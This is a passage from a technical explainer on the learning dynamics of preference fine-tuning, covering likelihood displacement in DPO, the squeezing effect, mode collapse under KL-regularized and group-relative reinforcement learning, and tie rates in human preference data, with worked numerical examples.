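The following example has three tokens, two-entry vectors and η = 2. One can think of the first entry as how negative a word is and the second as how ordinary it is as a short reply. The labeller prefers "No" to "Never".

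| Token | Output vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 1) | +1.0 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Never (rejected) | (1.5, 0) | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | +3.0 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (−0.5, 1), so training moves the hidden state towards words that are less negative and more ordinary. "Yes" lies further in that direction than "No". The probability ratio of "No" to "Never" grows from 2 to about 24, which greatly reduces the loss, but the most likely answer is now "Yes", the opposite of what the labeller chose.

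The probability of "No" first rises, reaching about 0.65 when η is 0.6, and declines only after "Yes" has become likely enough to receive most of the further gain. With fixed output vectors, the direction of movement never changes, so many small steps have the same effect as one large step.

Razin and colleagues give the exact rate at which the chosen token's log probability changes (Theorem 4). Up to a positive factor, it is

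m − (1 − π(chosen) + π(rejected)) × W_chosen · W_rejected − [sum over all other tokens k of π(k) × W_k · (W_chosen − W_rejected)]

The term m is never negative and raises the chosen token's probability. The next term lowers it if the output vectors of the two compared tokens point in similar directions, and the bracketed sum lowers it if other likely tokens lie in the direction of the movement. In the example, the rate at the start is 1.475 − 1.05 − 0.15 = 0.275, so "No" gains probability. At η = 2, the rate is 1.16 − 0.87 − 0.81 = −0.52, so "No" loses probability. Most of the change comes from the bracketed sum, because "Yes" now has a weight of 0.54 instead of 0.10.

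These figures leave out a term that m also contains if training changes the output vectors, (1 − π(chosen) + π(rejected)) × ‖h‖², where ‖h‖² is the squared length of the hidden state. This term is the upward push from the case of independent scores. In the example, the hidden state that produces the starting probabilities is about (0.90, 1.14), with a squared length of 2.1, so the extra push would be 1.47. That would be more than enough to keep "No" ahead of "Yes" if the output vectors moved as fast as the hidden state. The chosen token falls only if the two downward terms together outweigh all of m, which is easier when the hidden state is short or moves quickly. In a real network, billions of parameters lie beneath the hidden state, so it may well move much faster than the output vectors.

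A companion result (Theorem 5) describes where the probability goes. The change in the log probability of a token k outside the pair is the sum of a term proportional to W_k · (W_chosen − W_rejected) and a term that is the same for all such tokens. The shared term includes (π(rejected) − π(chosen)) × ‖h‖², which is the drift of uncompared outputs found above.

The same geometry explains the shift to an opposite meaning. The direction (−0.5, 1) is the sum of (0.25, 0.25), which is parallel to the vector for "No", and (−0.75, 0.75), which is perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part is three times as long and points exactly towards "Yes". When the chosen and rejected tokens are similar, subtracting one vector from the other cancels most of what they share, and the remainder may have little to do with the chosen token's meaning. Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, where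 training to prefer "No" over "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes".

### Longer outputs and the CHES score

For outputs of many tokens, the rate of change also depends on dot products between hidden states (Theorem 6). The model computes a hidden state at each position from the prompt and the tokens so far. The dot products pair each position of the chosen output with every position of the rejected output and of the chosen output itself. Each dot product has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's prediction errors at the two positions.

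The coefficient tends to be positive when the same token comes next at both positions. If "the" follows similar hidden states in both outputs, lowering its probability in the rejected output also lowers its probability in the chosen one.

Razin and colleagues found that the coefficients are mostly positive in three open models and two preference datasets. They therefore set all of them to one, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

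CHES = (Σ h_chosen) · (Σ h_rejected) − ‖Σ h_chosen‖²

One adds up the hidden states from which the model predicts each token, separately for the chosen and the rejected output. The score is the dot product of the two sums minus the squared length of the chosen output's sum. A higher score means the model represents the two outputs more similarly, and the theory then predicts a larger fall in the chosen output's probability.

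If the chosen sum is (3, 1) and the rejected sum is (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If the rejected sum is (0, 2) instead, the score is 2 − 10 = −8. The score isn't symmetric, since swapping the outputs in the first example gives 13 − 17 = −4.

Length strongly affects the score. In Llama-3-8B, over 99 per cent of the dot products between hidden states of different responses in the UltraFeedback dataset were positive, so a longer rejected output adds more positive terms and raises the score. A length-normalised version divides the dot product by the product of the two lengths, and the squared term by the square of the chosen output's length. The researchers used this version to filter training data.

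The theory uses the unconstrained features model, a strong simplification that treats the output vectors and the hidden state after every possible prefix as separate parameters that training can change freely. In a real network, the same weights compute all hidden states, so changing one hidden state changes many others. The theory also assumes infinitely small training steps.

CHES predicts how much probability the chosen output loses, but not whether good or bad outputs gain it, so it cannot tell us in general whether the loss is harmless. Theorem 7 gives the rate of change for any third output, but the signs of its coefficients are hard to predict when outputs are long.

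Comparisons on other prompts can add to the fall. Suppose that "No" is the chosen answer to one prompt, and that a different prompt has "Sure" as its chosen answer and "Maybe" as its rejected one. According to Theorem 8, which covers single-token outputs, training on the other prompt changes the log probability of "No" on this one in proportion to

(π(Maybe) − π(Sure)) × h · h′

The probabilities in this formula are those for the prompt about "No", and h and h′ are the hidden states of the two prompts. The formula is the drift of uncompared outputs multiplied by the similarity of the prompts. If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.10 and "Maybe" 0.04 on this prompt, "No" loses log probability at a rate of 0.06 times the similarity. One such comparison has little effect, but a dataset has many thousands. The researchers found positive similarities for all pairs of prompts they checked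 in one group of yes-or-no questions.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study the half of the loss that pushes the rejected output down. They keep the hidden state fixed and train only the output vectors. A step that lowers the log probability of an output y then changes the scores as follows, where η now also absorbs the squared length of the hidden state:

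- the score of y falls by η × (1 − π(y))
- the score of every other output k rises by η × π(k)

The step raises the scores of other outputs because this enlarges the denominator, which also makes y less likely. The increase is largest for outputs that are already likely, since raising their scores enlarges the denominator most. The table shows three alternative steps from the same starting point, each with η = 1.

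| Step | First output | Second output | Third output | Fourth output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Push down the fourth | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Push down the second | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Push down the first | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Lowering the fourth output's probability frees less than 0.02, yet the first output gains almost 0.11. The rest comes from the second and third outputs, which the training step did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. If the first and third outputs are good and the other two are bad, the step only slightly lowers the probability of the bad output it targets, while the good third output loses more than a third of its probability.

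Working out the effect of a small step gives a simple test. An output k gains probability if

π(k) + π(y) > [sum of all squared probabilities]

and loses probability otherwise. The sum of squares is large when one output dominates, and here it is 0.537. When the fourth output is y, the left side is 0.72 for the first output but only 0.22 for the second and 0.10 for the third. When the first output is y, the left side exceeds 0.70 for all the others, and all of them gain. If all four outputs started at 0.25, pushing down any one of them would raise the other three equally.

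The test agrees with Ren's doctoral thesis, which lists two guaranteed effects. The output that training pushes down loses probability, and the most likely of the other outputs gains it. Ren describes the remaining effects as tendencies. Likely outputs usually gain probability and unlikely ones usually lose it, and the effect is stronger if the distribution is already concentrated or the rejected output is already improbable.

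*Gradient-Gated DPO* reproduced five cases from this analysis with a plain softmax classifier and found extreme squeezing when the step pushed down a low-probability class. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same simplified model, with a negative learning rate for the rejected output.

### Why the two halves of a comparison may not cancel

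When DPO pushes the rejected output down, it also pushes the chosen output up. The upward push changes the scores in the opposite way, raising the chosen score by η × (1 − π(chosen)) and lowering the score of every other output k by η × π(k). If both outputs are single tokens that follow the same prompt, the π(k) terms from the two pushes cancel exactly. The chosen score then rises by η, the rejected score falls by η, and the other scores stay the same, as they do when scores are independent.

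In the four-output example, suppose the second output beats the fourth. With both halves of the step, the probabilities become 0.53, 0.41, 0.06 and 0.006, so the dominant output loses probability instead of gaining it.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* proposes that squeezing is why long DPO training makes even chosen outputs less likely. Razin and colleagues object that, by their Proposition 3, the chosen output's probability cannot fall in the setting which that paper analyzes. They conclude that squeezing does not fully explain likelihood displacement and that a theory of it must allow the hidden states to change.

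Ren accepts that the squeezing terms cancel for a single token, but replies that real outputs soon diverge. For example, a chosen output might begin "I think" and a rejected one "I don't believe". The word "I" is the same in both, so its contribution cancels. At the second word the context is still the same, so the squeezing terms cancel. From the third word on, one context contains "think" and the other contains "don't", so the two halves of the training step act on different predictions.

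The incomplete cancellation can be worked out for fixed hidden states of length 1. Let s_c be the dot product of some context's hidden state with that of the chosen output's context, and s_r the dot product with that of the rejected output's context. If the model predicts the same next-token probabilities in all three contexts, the leftover change in the score of token k is

η × (s_r − s_c) × π(k)

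This is zero if the context is equally similar to both. In the rejected output's own context, s_r is 1, so if s_c is 0.5, half of the squeezing remains. In the chosen output's own context, the sign is reversed, so the remaining effect flattens predictions. A single comparison therefore squeezes contexts that resemble the rejected output more than the chosen one. The chosen output can lose probability this way only through other comparisons whose rejected contexts resemble its own.

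Ren argues that this happens because the upward pushes act locally and the downward pushes act globally. Many words can complete "My favourite video game is", and each chosen output raises the probability of the word it uses. A downward push on any unlikely word moves probability to the word that is already most likely. Over thousands of comparisons, the upward pushes would be spread across many words, while the downward pushes would add up in favour of that one word.

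He tested this in a small simulation in which each token depends only on the one before it. The vocabulary had 16 tokens, and the hidden states were random and fixed. The chosen and rejected sequences were random strings of equal length, so no token was better than any other. Training on chosen sequences alone made the predictions flatter, while training on both chosen and rejected sequences made them more concentrated. The simulation shows that squeezing can still occur when the loss includes both the chosen and rejected terms, but neither it nor the argument proves that chosen outputs must lose probability in a large model.

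### Outputs that the model would not write itself

Preference datasets often contain outputs written by people or other models. Training on these outputs is off-policy, while on-policy training uses the model's own samples. A rejected off-policy output may contain many tokens that are very unlikely under the model. By the test above, a smaller π(y) makes it harder for the other outputs to gain, so more of them lose probability to the favourite. On-policy samples mostly contain tokens that are likely under the model, and pushing those down concentrates probability less or even spreads it out.

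DPO scales the gradient for each pair by β(1 − a), which shrinks as the predicted chance a approaches 1. But a depends on how far the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities has moved from its value under the reference model, not on how likely the rejected output is. At the start of training, a is 0.5 for every pair, so the factor is β/2 even when the rejected output is already very improbable.

The push also weakens slowly. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, a study of models that process both images and text, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) point to values of a between 0.8 and 0.99 as a range where the remaining push can still do damage. If β is 0.1, a reaches 0.8 only when the ratio of the chosen output's probability to the rejected output's has grown about a millionfold, and the push is then still 40 per cent of its initial strength.

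Zhang and colleagues expect the problem to be worst when β is high. However, the formula gives the opposite result when the ratio has increased a millionfold. The factor β(1 − a) is then about one millionth if β is 1, but 0.02 if β is 0.1.

### Squeezing between whole sequences

The squeezing proof concerns the choice of one token. In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend it to whole sequences, as part of a method for keeping reinforcement learning from concentrating on a few solutions. They treat each complete sequence as one candidate in a softmax over all sequences, with its log probability as its score. They conclude that lowering the score of one unlikely sequence makes nearly all the others less likely and shifts probability to the most likely one.

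The derivation contains a sign error. Lowering one score and leaving the rest unchanged makes the denominator smaller, so the probability of every other sequence rises by the same factor. In the four-output example, lowering only the fourth score by 1 raises the other probabilities from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.08 to about 0.709, 0.203 and 0.081.

The conclusion does follow from the full gradient, which also raises the score of every other sequence y by η × P(y), where P(y) is that sequence's probability. The token-level argument then applies unchanged, and the most likely sequence takes probability from less likely ones.

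For long texts, however, the sequence-level model predicts only a weak effect. Even the most likely essay on a topic may have a probability far below 0.01, and with η = 1 its score would rise by less than 0.01. Individual tokens often have probabilities near 1, so the token-level effect can be strong at many positions in the same text. The sequence-level model also gives each sequence an independent score, which no language model does. It is therefore more informative for short answers, or for prompts that already get almost the same response from the language model every time.

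### What each analysis explains

The analyses differ mainly in what they allow training to change, and this determines which losses of probability they can explain.

| Analysis | What training can change | Chosen output falls | Good output that lost a comparison falls | Good output that nobody compared falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scores | Each output's score, separately | Never | Always | Yes, if the chosen output is more likely than the rejected one |
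| Shared representation (Razin and colleagues) | Hidden states and output vectors | Possible, and more likely if the model represents the two compared outputs similarly | Usually | Depends on its output vector and hidden states |
| Squeezing effect (Ren and Sutherland) | Output vectors only | Not for single tokens after the same prompt; possibly for longer outputs | Always, when the downward push acts alone | Yes, unless it is among the most likely outputs |

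The entry is "usually" because, when training moves the hidden state, a rejected output can become more likely if the chosen output gains even more probability and some third output loses a lot.

None of these formulas includes the quality of an output. Each step depends on which outputs were labelled chosen and rejected, on current probabilities, and on similarities inside the network. A good output that nobody compared will lose probability unless these factors happen to prevent it.

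The analyses also make different predictions about B and C, the two good outputs that are not in the comparison between A and D. With independent scores, the probabilities of B and C shrink by the same factor, so B remains twice as likely as C. Squeezing raises the ratio of B's probability to C's because B was already more likely. A moving hidden state can change the ratio in either direction, depending on the two output vectors. All three mechanisms can act in the same training run, so a change in this ratio would rule out independent scores as the whole explanation but would not by itself distinguish between the other two mechanisms.

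## Proofs about reward maximisation: why equal rewards do not give equal probabilities

Unlike DPO, which replaced it, reinforcement learning with a separate reward model scores every output, including those that nobody compared, so training can lower the probability of a bad output such as E if it starts to rise. Two equally good outputs can also have equal rewards, whereas a hard label makes one of them the loser. But equal rewards do not make outputs equally likely.

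Most of the proofs on this point assume that a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, so all correct answers have the same reward. Developers use this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), to train models for mathematics and coding. A reward model would rarely score two answers exactly alike, and the factor 1/β magnifies even small differences, so the 1-or-0 reward is the most favourable case for spreading probability across correct answers.

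### The optimum with a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty maximises

J(π) = average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The derivation of DPO starts from the exact optimum of this objective, and a short proof of that optimum appears in Dymetman (2026), *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where R(y) is the reward and Z is the sum of the numerator over all outputs. Solving for the reward gives R(y) = β × [log π*(y) − log π_ref(y) + log Z]. If we put this into J, the terms with π_ref cancel and leave

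J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only if π equals π*. So π* is the only optimum. It is the reference model with each output's probability reweighted according to its reward.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, divide the formula for one output by the formula for another. Z cancels:

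π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp( (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β )

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, so the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio at any β, as in Xiao and colleagues' 99-to-1 example. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, a common one with probability 0.6 and a rare one with probability 0.006, and wrong answers have the remaining 0.394.

| | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answers | Ratio of common to rare |
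|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.0060 | 0.394 | 100 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.799 | 0.0080 | 0.193 | 100 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0.00003 | 100 |

The acceptable mass rises from 0.606 to nearly 1, while the effective number of acceptable outputs is 1.06 in every row. Lowering β makes the model more accurate but does not change the rare answer's share of the acceptable mass.

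The title of the paper by GX-Chen and colleagues is stronger than this result. When correct answers have equal rewards, the optimal policy is exactly as concentrated among them as the reference model, so two correct answers that start out equally likely remain so.

The ratio formula also gives the extra reward that a less likely output needs to become as likely as another, which is β times the natural logarithm of their probability ratio in the reference model. For a ratio of 100 to 1, this is 4.6 × β, or 0.46 if β is 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula in a simulation with two good outputs, where the one less likely in the reference model had a reward of 1 and the other 0.75. The formula predicts that the higher-reward output becomes the more likely one when β falls below 0.132, and in the simulation this happened between 0.15 and 0.10. Their proposed remedy gives rare good outputs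 exactly the extra reward that the formula requires.

When rewards are 0 and 1, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). Dymetman calculates that reaching 90 per cent accuracy requires a β of about 0.45 if the reference model is right half the time, and 0.23 if it is right a tenth of the time. The same β can therefore set a target that is easy to reach for one model but hard to reach for another.

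### Without a penalty, the optimum is not unique

As β shrinks towards zero, π* approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with all wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up in proportion. At β = 0 exactly, the objective is only the average reward, so every model that always answers correctly scores 1, whether it always gives the same answer or divides its probability evenly among a thousand correct ones.

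*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves the same indifference and starts its theory from it. This result conflicts with a proposition in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which states that without an entropy term any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct answer. The proof of that proposition relies on a theorem that guarantees a linear program at least one optimum at a corner, which here means putting all the probability on one answer. The theorem does not exclude other optima. If two answers are correct, dividing the probability equally between them also earns an average reward of 1.

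So if training without a penalty ends in collapse, the cause must lie in the path that training takes.

### Group-relative training step by step

The usual method for rewards of this kind is group-relative training, and GRPO is its best-known form. For each prompt, the model samples a group of K answers, and the program scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score. GRPO also divides this difference by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the log probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. It clips large changes to limit how far a single update can move the model.

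Suppose a prompt has a common correct answer with probability 0.5, a rare correct answer with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.4. In a typical group of ten samples, the common answer appears five times, the rare one once and the wrong one four times. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 0.6, so every correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and every wrong one −0.6. (Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.49, would enlarge all of these by the same factor.) Both correct answers have the same advantage, but training reinforces the common one five times and the rare one only once.

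If each answer has its own score in a softmax, the gradient of the average reward changes that score by η × probability × advantage. With η = 1, one step gives:

| | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| Advantage | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Change in score | +0.20 | +0.04 | −0.24 |
| Probability after | 0.593 | 0.101 | 0.306 |

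The gap between the scores of the two correct answers grows by 0.16, so the ratio of their probabilities rises from 5 to 5 × exp(0.16), or about 5.9. Their total probability rises by 0.094, and nearly all of that increase goes to the common answer.

### Why one theory predicts a constant ratio and another a growing one

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general rule behind this step. For any two outputs i and j, the log of their probability ratio changes at the rate

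π(i) × advantage(i) − π(j) × advantage(j)

When two outputs have equal positive advantages, the more likely one always becomes more likely relative to the other. In the example, the gap between the two correct answers' probabilities also widens, from 0.40 to 0.49, and a wider gap speeds up the drift as long as the advantage stays the same. An output can fall further behind even if it earns a higher reward. If the common answer in the example earned 0.8 and the rare one 1, their advantages would be 0.3 and 0.5. Multiplying each advantage by the answer's probability gives 0.15 and 0.05, so the common answer would still pull ahead at first.

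Sinha and colleagues conclude that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable. In this example that is true only in the very long run, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks towards zero as errors become rare, which slows the drift. The next table shows the results of following the exact gradient in very small steps without a KL penalty, alongside the tilted optimum with the same accuracy. Each cell gives the probabilities of the common and the rare correct answer.

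| Acceptable mass | Optimum with a KL penalty | Path without a penalty | Ratio on this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (start) | 0.50 and 0.10 | 0.50 and 0.10 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 and 0.15 | 0.82 and 0.08 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 0.825 and 0.165 | 0.96 and 0.03 | 33 |
| 0.9999 | 0.833 and 0.167 | 0.997 and 0.003 | about 320 |

GX-Chen and colleagues predict a constant ratio because they describe the end point of training with a KL penalty. Sinha and colleagues predict a growing ratio because they describe the movement caused by the reward alone. Lochab and colleagues obtain the same drift with β set to zero throughout. The two results are compatible. The KL penalty is zero at the start, when the trained model and the reference model are identical, so it does not change the first step. After that step, with β at 0.01, the penalty lowers the common answer's reward by about 0.002, while the answer's advantage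 is still 0.31. The penalty becomes comparable to the advantage only when errors are rare. With exact gradients and unlimited time, the ratio would then return to 5.

The growing ratio also depends on the optimisation method, although Sinha and colleagues present it as independent of this. Ordinary gradient ascent on a softmax includes each answer's probability as a factor in its score change. The natural gradient, another standard method, removes this factor, so it would raise the scores of both correct answers by the same amount and leave the ratio of their probabilities at 5.

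Sampling also causes drift. If two correct answers are equally likely, the exact gradient does not separate them, but a sampled group of ten may contain four of one and two of the other. The first answer's probability then rises more, which makes it more likely to be ahead in the next group. In a small simulation by Lochab and colleagues, three correct outputs started equally likely, and GRPO amplified whichever one happened to get ahead until it dominated.

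GX-Chen and colleagues showed in an experiment that the path training takes can affect the result even with a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to answer either "1" or "2", and rewarded both equally. Across a range of values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with a single answer. Most of these ended with "1", which was more probable under the reference model, and the others with "2". The tilted optimum would have kept "1" more probable in every run, so it cannot explain the runs that ended with "2".

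### Objectives that would give equal probabilities

Sinha and colleagues trace the drift to the factor π(i), and propose to cancel it by dividing each output's reward by its current probability. The score of output i then changes at the rate

R(i) − π(i) × [sum of all rewards]

In the three-answer example, the rewards add up to 2. The common answer's score changes by 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, the rare answer's by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, and the wrong answer's by −0.8. One step with η = 1 lowers the ratio of the common answer's probability to the rare answer's from 5 to about 2.2. The probabilities stop changing when they are proportional to the rewards, which here gives each correct answer 0.5. If wrong answers received a small reward instead of zero, each would have a small probability, and a large number of them could together have most of the probability, as with exact preference matching.

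Their theory concerns outcomes rather than individual texts, and an outcome that the model can reach in many ways starts with an advantage. They illustrate this with a grid in which 35 routes lead to one goal and 7 to another, and both goals earn the same reward. A model trained with GRPO reached both goals early in training, but ended up going to the one with 35 routes nearly every time, despite an added term that rewarded entropy.

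Lochab and colleagues argue that the target should be the uniform-correct policy, which gives all correct answers the same probability and wrong answers none. One of their reasons is that this policy is robust to changes in which answers are correct. If one of two correct answers stops working, a model that divided its probability equally between them is still right half the time, whereas a model that divided it 5 to 1 may be right only a sixth of the time. They prove that the uniform division has the best worst case.

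Their other reason is that this policy maximises reward plus a small multiple τ of the entropy. That holds only in the limit as τ goes to zero. An entropy term is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference model, so by the tilted formula wrong answers keep some probability at any positive τ. The correct answers do get equal probability, because the uniform reference model already gives them equal probability.

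### Small β in a model with limited capacity

The results so far let the model set every output's probability freely. Dymetman asks what happens if the model cannot represent the filtered model. He compares two candidate models by the difference in their objective:

J(second) − J(first) = [difference in accuracy] − β × [difference in KL divergence from the reference]

When β is small enough, even a tiny advantage in accuracy outweighs any loss of spread. In one of his examples, the filtered model gives three correct outputs probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and two candidates are compared. One stays close to these proportions and is right 93 per cent of the time. The other is right 98 per cent of the time but gives a single output a probability of 0.88. On his figures, this more concentrated candidate scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064.

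Dymetman expects this to favour collapse in language models, because learning to repeat one correct answer is easy, while spreading probability over all correct answers in the right proportions requires coordination at every token. He calls this a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee.

He illustrates it with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as correct if the first token equals the last. The trained model conditions each token only on the previous one, so it has no direct access to the first token when it generates the last. At β = 0.2 it gives 97 per cent of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it gives 97 per cent to 000 alone. The filtered model gives about half of its probability to the other six correct sequences.

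The limited memory explains only part of this. If the model is always correct, it can produce at most three sequences, one for each middle token, so it must lose at least six of the nine. But it could produce 000, 111 and 222 by copying the previous token each time, which would be just as accurate as producing only 000 and closer to the reference model. The narrowing from three sequences to one must come from the path of gradient ascent. Dymetman reports a similar effect in a model with enough memory to represent the filtered model. That model also collapsed at small β, but much less when he started training from a solution found at a moderate β.

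### Does a KL penalty prevent collapse?

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to invent subtle errors in mathematical solutions and another to detect them. They need the first model to keep producing varied errors, and they argue that it cannot collapse onto one output or a few. Their proof is that if the reference model gives every output a probability above zero, then the tilted optimum π* does too, because an exponential is never zero.

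The premise is correct, but the conclusion does not follow because a probability above zero can still be negligible. Juneja and colleagues remark that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward outputs as the penalty weakens. If two answers have equal rewards but one is 100 times as likely as the other, the rarer answer satisfies their theorem at every β, although users would hardly ever see it.

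Low-probability outputs are a problem for training as well as for users, because the model learns only from the outputs it samples. Lochab and colleagues give the chance that an output with probability p appears at least once in a group of K as 1 − (1 − p)^K. For a group of 16, this is about 9 per cent if p is 0.006, and about 0.16 per cent if p is 0.0001. An output with probability far below 1/K is absent from nearly every group, so its reward has almost no influence on training, and it loses probability whenever training raises the probability of the other outputs.

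The penalty may not raise the probability of such an output either. Some implementations subtract the penalty from the reward before computing advantages. If a group then contains the same answer 16 times, every copy has the same reward and penalty, so every advantage is zero and the model does not change. Training may therefore never reach the optimum that the theorem describes.

### The difference from DPO

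With an accurate reward, a small step along the exact gradient of the average reward cannot lower the acceptable mass. The DPO loss does not guarantee this. In the five-output example, the loss improved while the acceptable mass fell from 0.85 to 0.455, because the bad output E appeared in no comparison. Under reward maximisation, the model would sample E more often as it became more likely, and each sample would have a negative advantage. However, a reward model fitted to comparisons can be wrong about outputs unlike those it was trained on, and then the guarantee may not hold.

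Nothing comparable protects the spread of probability across correct answers. Without a penalty, the probability of the rare correct answer drops from 0.10 to 0.03 by the time the model is 99 per cent accurate, even though the program marked that answer correct every time it appeared. To lower its probability, a DPO label would have had to mark it as the loser of a comparison.

Lochab and colleagues use this narrowing to explain why RLVR often improves pass@1 but lowers pass@k for large k. It cannot be the whole explanation, because pass@k on a single problem depends only on the total probability of acceptable outputs, which rises here. Pass@k can fall only if the narrowing spreads through shared parameters to other problems where the favoured approach fails and one of the abandoned approaches would have worked.

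## Human judgements: how often compared outputs are equally good

A hard label on two equally good outputs marks one of them as the loser, and the proofs show what training can then do to that output's probability. The practical effect depends on how many such labels the training data contain and on how the loser is chosen, because random choices can cancel out over many prompts, unlike a shared bias.

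### Ties in preference datasets

UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains 383,000 pairs of answers. GPT-4 scored each answer on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well it expressed its own certainty. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports that 17.0 per cent of the pairs, or about 65,000, have identical overall scores. In the binarised version, which names a winner and a loser for every pair and is often used for DPO, the share is 12.1 per cent.

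In one of these pairs, the question is about the profession of Ninette de Valois. Both answers say that she was a ballet dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet, and both scored 8.5. The recorded winner differs mainly in word order and an added line, "Confidence: 95%". At the start of training, DPO gives this pair the same weight as one whose losing answer is nonsense.

The same paper reports a tie rate of 29.4 per cent in a published set of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote on the answers. The site also lets users vote that both answers are bad. The paper does not state whether its tie rate includes those votes, so some of the ties may be between unacceptable answers.

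*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compared tie rates across pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes. Models of similar strength tied more often (the correlation between tie rate and winning margin was −0.575). The median tie rate among the most closely matched models was 21.1 per cent. This is lower than the 29.4 per cent for all conversations, so the two analyses probably used different data or counted ties differently.

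The tie rate depends even more on the question annotators answer. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a seven-language benchmark for testing models that act as judges, human annotators called 13.8 per cent of comparisons a tie on overall quality, 42.7 per cent on relevance and 72.4 per cent on truthfulness. So in more than half of the comparisons, they saw no difference in truthfulness but still named an overall winner. The tie rate on overall quality ranged from 2.0 per cent in Hindi to 33.5 per cent in Urdu. Both the annotators and the answers differed between languages, so either could explain the range.

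No single number therefore gives the share of equally good pairs. Counting only exact ties in a numerical score probably underestimates this share, because a user may not notice any difference between answers scored 8.5 and 8.25.

### Twenty-five votes on each comparison

Most datasets have too few votes per pair to show how divided people are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected far more. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, consists of 26,000 real requests to chatbots that have no single right answer, such as a request for a motto or a short advertisement. (They also used it to measure how much models repeat themselves.) For 50 of these prompts, they gathered 31,250 human judgements of two kinds:

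- 18,750 ratings: 15 responses per prompt, each rated from 1 to 5 by 25 people
- 12,500 comparisons: 10 pairs of responses per prompt, each judged by 25 people

Annotators could rate either response "much better" or "slightly better", or say that the two were similar or hard to tell apart. The 2,296 annotators came from the recruitment site Prolific. All had to have English as their first language and an approval rate of at least 99 per cent for earlier work there. To get varied responses, the researchers pooled the outputs of many models, sorted them into 15 clusters per prompt and took one output from each.

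They measured disagreement by the entropy of the 25 votes. Entropy is zero if everyone chooses the same option and reaches its maximum, log 5 or about 1.61, if five people choose each option. The comparisons' entropies were skewed towards the high end, and for some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly over all five options. The ratings of single responses showed a similar pattern.

Entropy can be high even when people agree on the winner. If 13 people call the first response much better and 12 call it slightly better, the entropy is 0.69, although all 25 prefer the same response. The prompts are also designed to elicit disagreement, so the results do not carry over to factual questions or to an average training set.

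### How well automatic scores match people

Preference labels and rewards often come from models, so Jiang and colleagues tested whether automatic scores agree with people on responses of similar quality. They compared the average human rating with perplexity from 56 language models, rewards from six highly ranked reward models, and ratings from two judge models (GPT-4o and Prometheus, each with two sets of instructions). For perplexity, they treated likelier text as better.

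The table gives the correlations with human ratings, first for all 750 responses and then for subsets with similar ratings. The researchers chose these subsets either from all responses together or separately within each prompt. (The paper calls the correlations Pearson in its text and Spearman in its tables.)

| Responses included | Language models | Reward models | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
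| All | 0.361 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| Most similar 80%, from all prompts together | 0.247 | 0.183 | 0.157 |
| Most similar 40%, from all prompts together | 0.149 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| Most similar 80%, within each prompt | 0.365 | 0.316 | 0.268 |
| Most similar 40%, within each prompt | 0.341 | 0.300 | 0.226 |

Agreement falls by more than half when the subset comes from all prompts together. It falls only a little for reward models, and almost not at all for language models, when the subset comes from each prompt separately. Selecting within each prompt leaves differences between prompts in the data, which may keep the correlations from falling.

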